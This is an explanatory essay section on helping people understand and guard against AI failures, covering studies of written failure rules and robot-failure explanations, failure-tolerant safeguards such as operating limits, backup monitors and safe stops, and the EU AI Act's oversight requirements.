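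A rule also has to depend on something people can recognise before they know the answer. In the traffic-light task, participants learned that the AI was correct on 90% of images with more than five lights but only 62% of those with one to four. This rule is hard to apply to a blurred image, because anyone who can count the lights already knows whether there is one. "Daytime or overcast weather" is easier to recognise, but the AI's accuracy in those conditions was 75%, close to its average.

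Mozannar and colleagues had previously asked people to work out an AI's weak spots from examples and describe them. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better than the others, which is a good reason to give people written rules. However, in the computer tests of the method, each group had to contain at least 1% of all cases. This limit keeps the list short enough to teach, but it would tend to exclude a failure that occurs once in a thousand cases, even if it were the most dangerous.

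### Helping a robot that has stopped

Operators who did not foresee a failure may still have to deal with it. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) studied whether explanations help people without technical training to do this. Participants watched simulations of a robot that was supposed to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter but stopped partway. There were six possible causes: the object could be missing, hidden, too far away or too close to other objects, or the robot could have lost track of its position or have a faulty motor controller.

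Each person diagnosed six failures without an explanation and then twelve new ones, for which the researchers divided people into five groups. The table shows what each group would learn if the carton were hidden.

| Information | What the person learns |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond the pictures |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the carton |
| Failed action and context | It could not find the carton because something is hiding it |
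| Failed action and history | It finished scanning the table but could not find the carton |
| All three | It finished scanning the table but could not find the carton because something is hiding it |

The analysis covered 70 people, after the researchers excluded ten who had diagnosed every failure correctly without help. Explanations that included the context helped people identify the cause better than explanations without it or no explanation at all. They also helped people choose a remedy better than no explanation did. Explanations that combined context and history worked best overall, and were especially useful for a lost robot or a faulty motor controller, failures that people could not see in the pictures.

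The result for causes partly measures reading comprehension, because an explanation with context states the cause. The choice of remedy is more informative, because people still have to work out that they should move whatever is hiding the carton. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020), a smaller study with 45 people, found that explanations with context led to better choices of remedy than explanations that named only the failed action. Both kinds of explanation made people feel more confident.

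The researchers wrote these explanations themselves, knowing what had gone wrong. For the 2021 work, they also trained a neural network to write them from the robot's sensor readings and recent actions. In an unfamiliar office, it described the six causes correctly about 82% of the time on average. It often confused objects that were too far away with objects that were too close to others. In a second experiment, with 41 people, explanations from the best version of the network helped people find the cause, but the improvement in remedies fell just short of statistical significance. With only 12 to 15 people per group, the experiment was too small to show that these explanations were as good as the handwritten ones.

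Diagnosing a failure is easier than anticipating it in several ways. The person already knows that something has gone wrong, and in this experiment the cause had to be one of six. Anticipating the failure would have meant picking out the run that was going to fail from many that looked normal. Once a robot has stopped, someone can also try another remedy if the first does not work. A driver cannot do this after a detector misses a pedestrian, and may not even know about the miss.

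A diagnosis can help an operator predict the next failure if the cause will be visible beforehand. Someone who learns that the robot could not find a hidden carton can expect trouble with any cluttered table and clear it first. Learning that the motor controller was faulty gives no clue about when it will fail again. Das and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict later failures. Such a test would show how much of this knowledge carries over.

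### Safeguards that need no forecast

Designers can also limit the harm from a failure without knowing which failure will occur. Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the Norwegian risk-management company DNV, argues for this in a digi.no opinion article, *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failures", 2026). He writes that nobody needs to understand every calculation in a model to judge whether a particular use is acceptable. Developers can test the model under difficult conditions, find out where it fails and work out the consequences.

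Agrell's example is an autonomous ship that misinterprets its surroundings and chooses a course that makes a collision more likely. The rest of the system then has to detect the mistake and intervene. Agrell suggests independent monitoring, fixed limits that the AI cannot exceed, human review of critical decisions, and automatic mechanisms that step in when something goes wrong.

**Operating limits**, such as speed limits, restrict where, when or how a system can act. Suppose a car's detector misses a pedestrian and the driver takes one second to react, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h but about 13 metres from 30 km/h. If the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead, the lower speed prevents the collision whether the detector failed because of low sun, a long coat or something nobody has thought of. The limit also slows every journey, including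 the great majority in which the detector works.

**Independent backup rules** check the system's decisions against a simple condition. A ship's monitor, for example, could use radar to calculate how close another vessel will come, and slow the ship if the distance falls below a set minimum. The rule works without any information about why the model chose the course, but it needs a sensible threshold and sensors that will not fail at the same time as the model's. Suppose the model chooses a dangerous course once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor catches 95% of these errors but also intervenes needlessly once in 1,000 hours. The crew would see about ten needless interventions for every useful one, and might be tempted to switch the monitor off.

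A backup that works well can hide the main model's failures, as it did when a rule-based system stopped the car for the cyclist. Operators should therefore be able to see when the backup has acted. They could also use a log of its interventions to learn where the main model tends to go wrong and anticipate later failures.

**Safe stops** put a system into a state in which it can do little harm. According to digi.no, autonomous and remotely operated ships already follow this principle and should be able to reach a safe state if important functions fail. What counts as safe depends on the surroundings. The kitchen robot can freeze, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger, and a ship without power may drift onto rocks. Designers have to plan for these surroundings, but they do not have to predict what will go wrong inside the model.

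Unlike the other measures, human review depends on a person recognising a bad decision. An operator who cannot tell a dangerous course from a safe one adds little protection. If operators review only decisions that cross a fixed limit, such as any course through shallow water, they at least know when to look closely.

Agrell also argues that waiting for perfect AI would be costly for Norwegian industry. DNV sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in companies deploying AI with such checks. The engineering argument is still strong for ships and cars, where an independent sensor can measure speed and distance. It is harder to apply to a model that gives medical advice, because no simple instrument can detect wrong advice.

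Safeguards also need rechecking as the system and its surroundings change. DNV (2026) recommends carrying out assurance throughout the working life of systems that use AI, not just once. If an update makes the ship's model change course faster, for instance, a monitor designed for the old version may intervene too late.

### What EU law requires overseers to understand

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these measures for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider, usually the developer, must give instructions to the organisation using the system. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Much of this information resembles the warnings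 that Cabrera and colleagues tested.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. Its provider must make it possible for them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
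- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

Neither article requires overseers to understand the model's internal calculations. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover features that help explain the output, but only where applicable. A provider of an opaque model could therefore comply if overseers know the model's limits, can interpret its output and can stop it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but EU lawmakers postponed them that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Separate EU safety laws cover cars, aircraft and ships' equipment, so the two articles do not apply to them directly. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

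The Act sets no passing score for how well an overseer must understand a system's limitations. A provider could measure this by asking overseers to predict whether the system will fail on unfamiliar cases, which would be much stronger evidence than a signed statement that they have read the instructions.
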